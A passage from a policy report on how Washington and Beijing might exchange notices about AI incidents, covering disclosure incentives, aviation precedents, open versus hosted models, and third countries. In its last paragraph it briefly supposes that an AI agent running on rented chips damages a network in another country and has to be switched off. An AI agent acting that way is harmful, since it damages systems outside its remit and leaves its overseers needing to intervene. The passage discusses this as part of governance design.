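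Companies hold most of the facts about accidents and may not want to share them, because a company that reports one risks bad publicity, lawsuits and new rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) looks to nuclear power, aviation and health care for models. American aviation encourages reports partly by protecting the identity of people who admit mistakes. Governments could similarly promise not to use a company's prompt report against it, but the promise would be hard to keep after an accident that killed people.

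If criminals run a published Chinese model on their own computers, its developer has no record of what they did and cannot warn anyone. American companies that keep their models on their own servers can usually check how their models were used. A promise to report misuse would therefore make China seem to break its word more often, even if both governments tried equally hard to keep it. A fair agreement would require each government to report only what it or its companies knew.

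Accidents may also involve countries outside the agreement. A Chinese company could rent American chips in Malaysia, and an agent running on them could damage a network in Australia. Making the developer's government responsible for the notice, wherever the chips are, would be simplest, but Malaysia might be the only country able to switch the agent off. Elmgren and Koh preferred to begin with two countries because more members would bring more agendas. MacCarthy and Schonander hoped the talks would later grow into a wider network of specialists, although the existing international network of AI safety institutes has left China out. Until then, Washington and Beijing could at least agree to send a copy of each notice to any country whose computers are involved.
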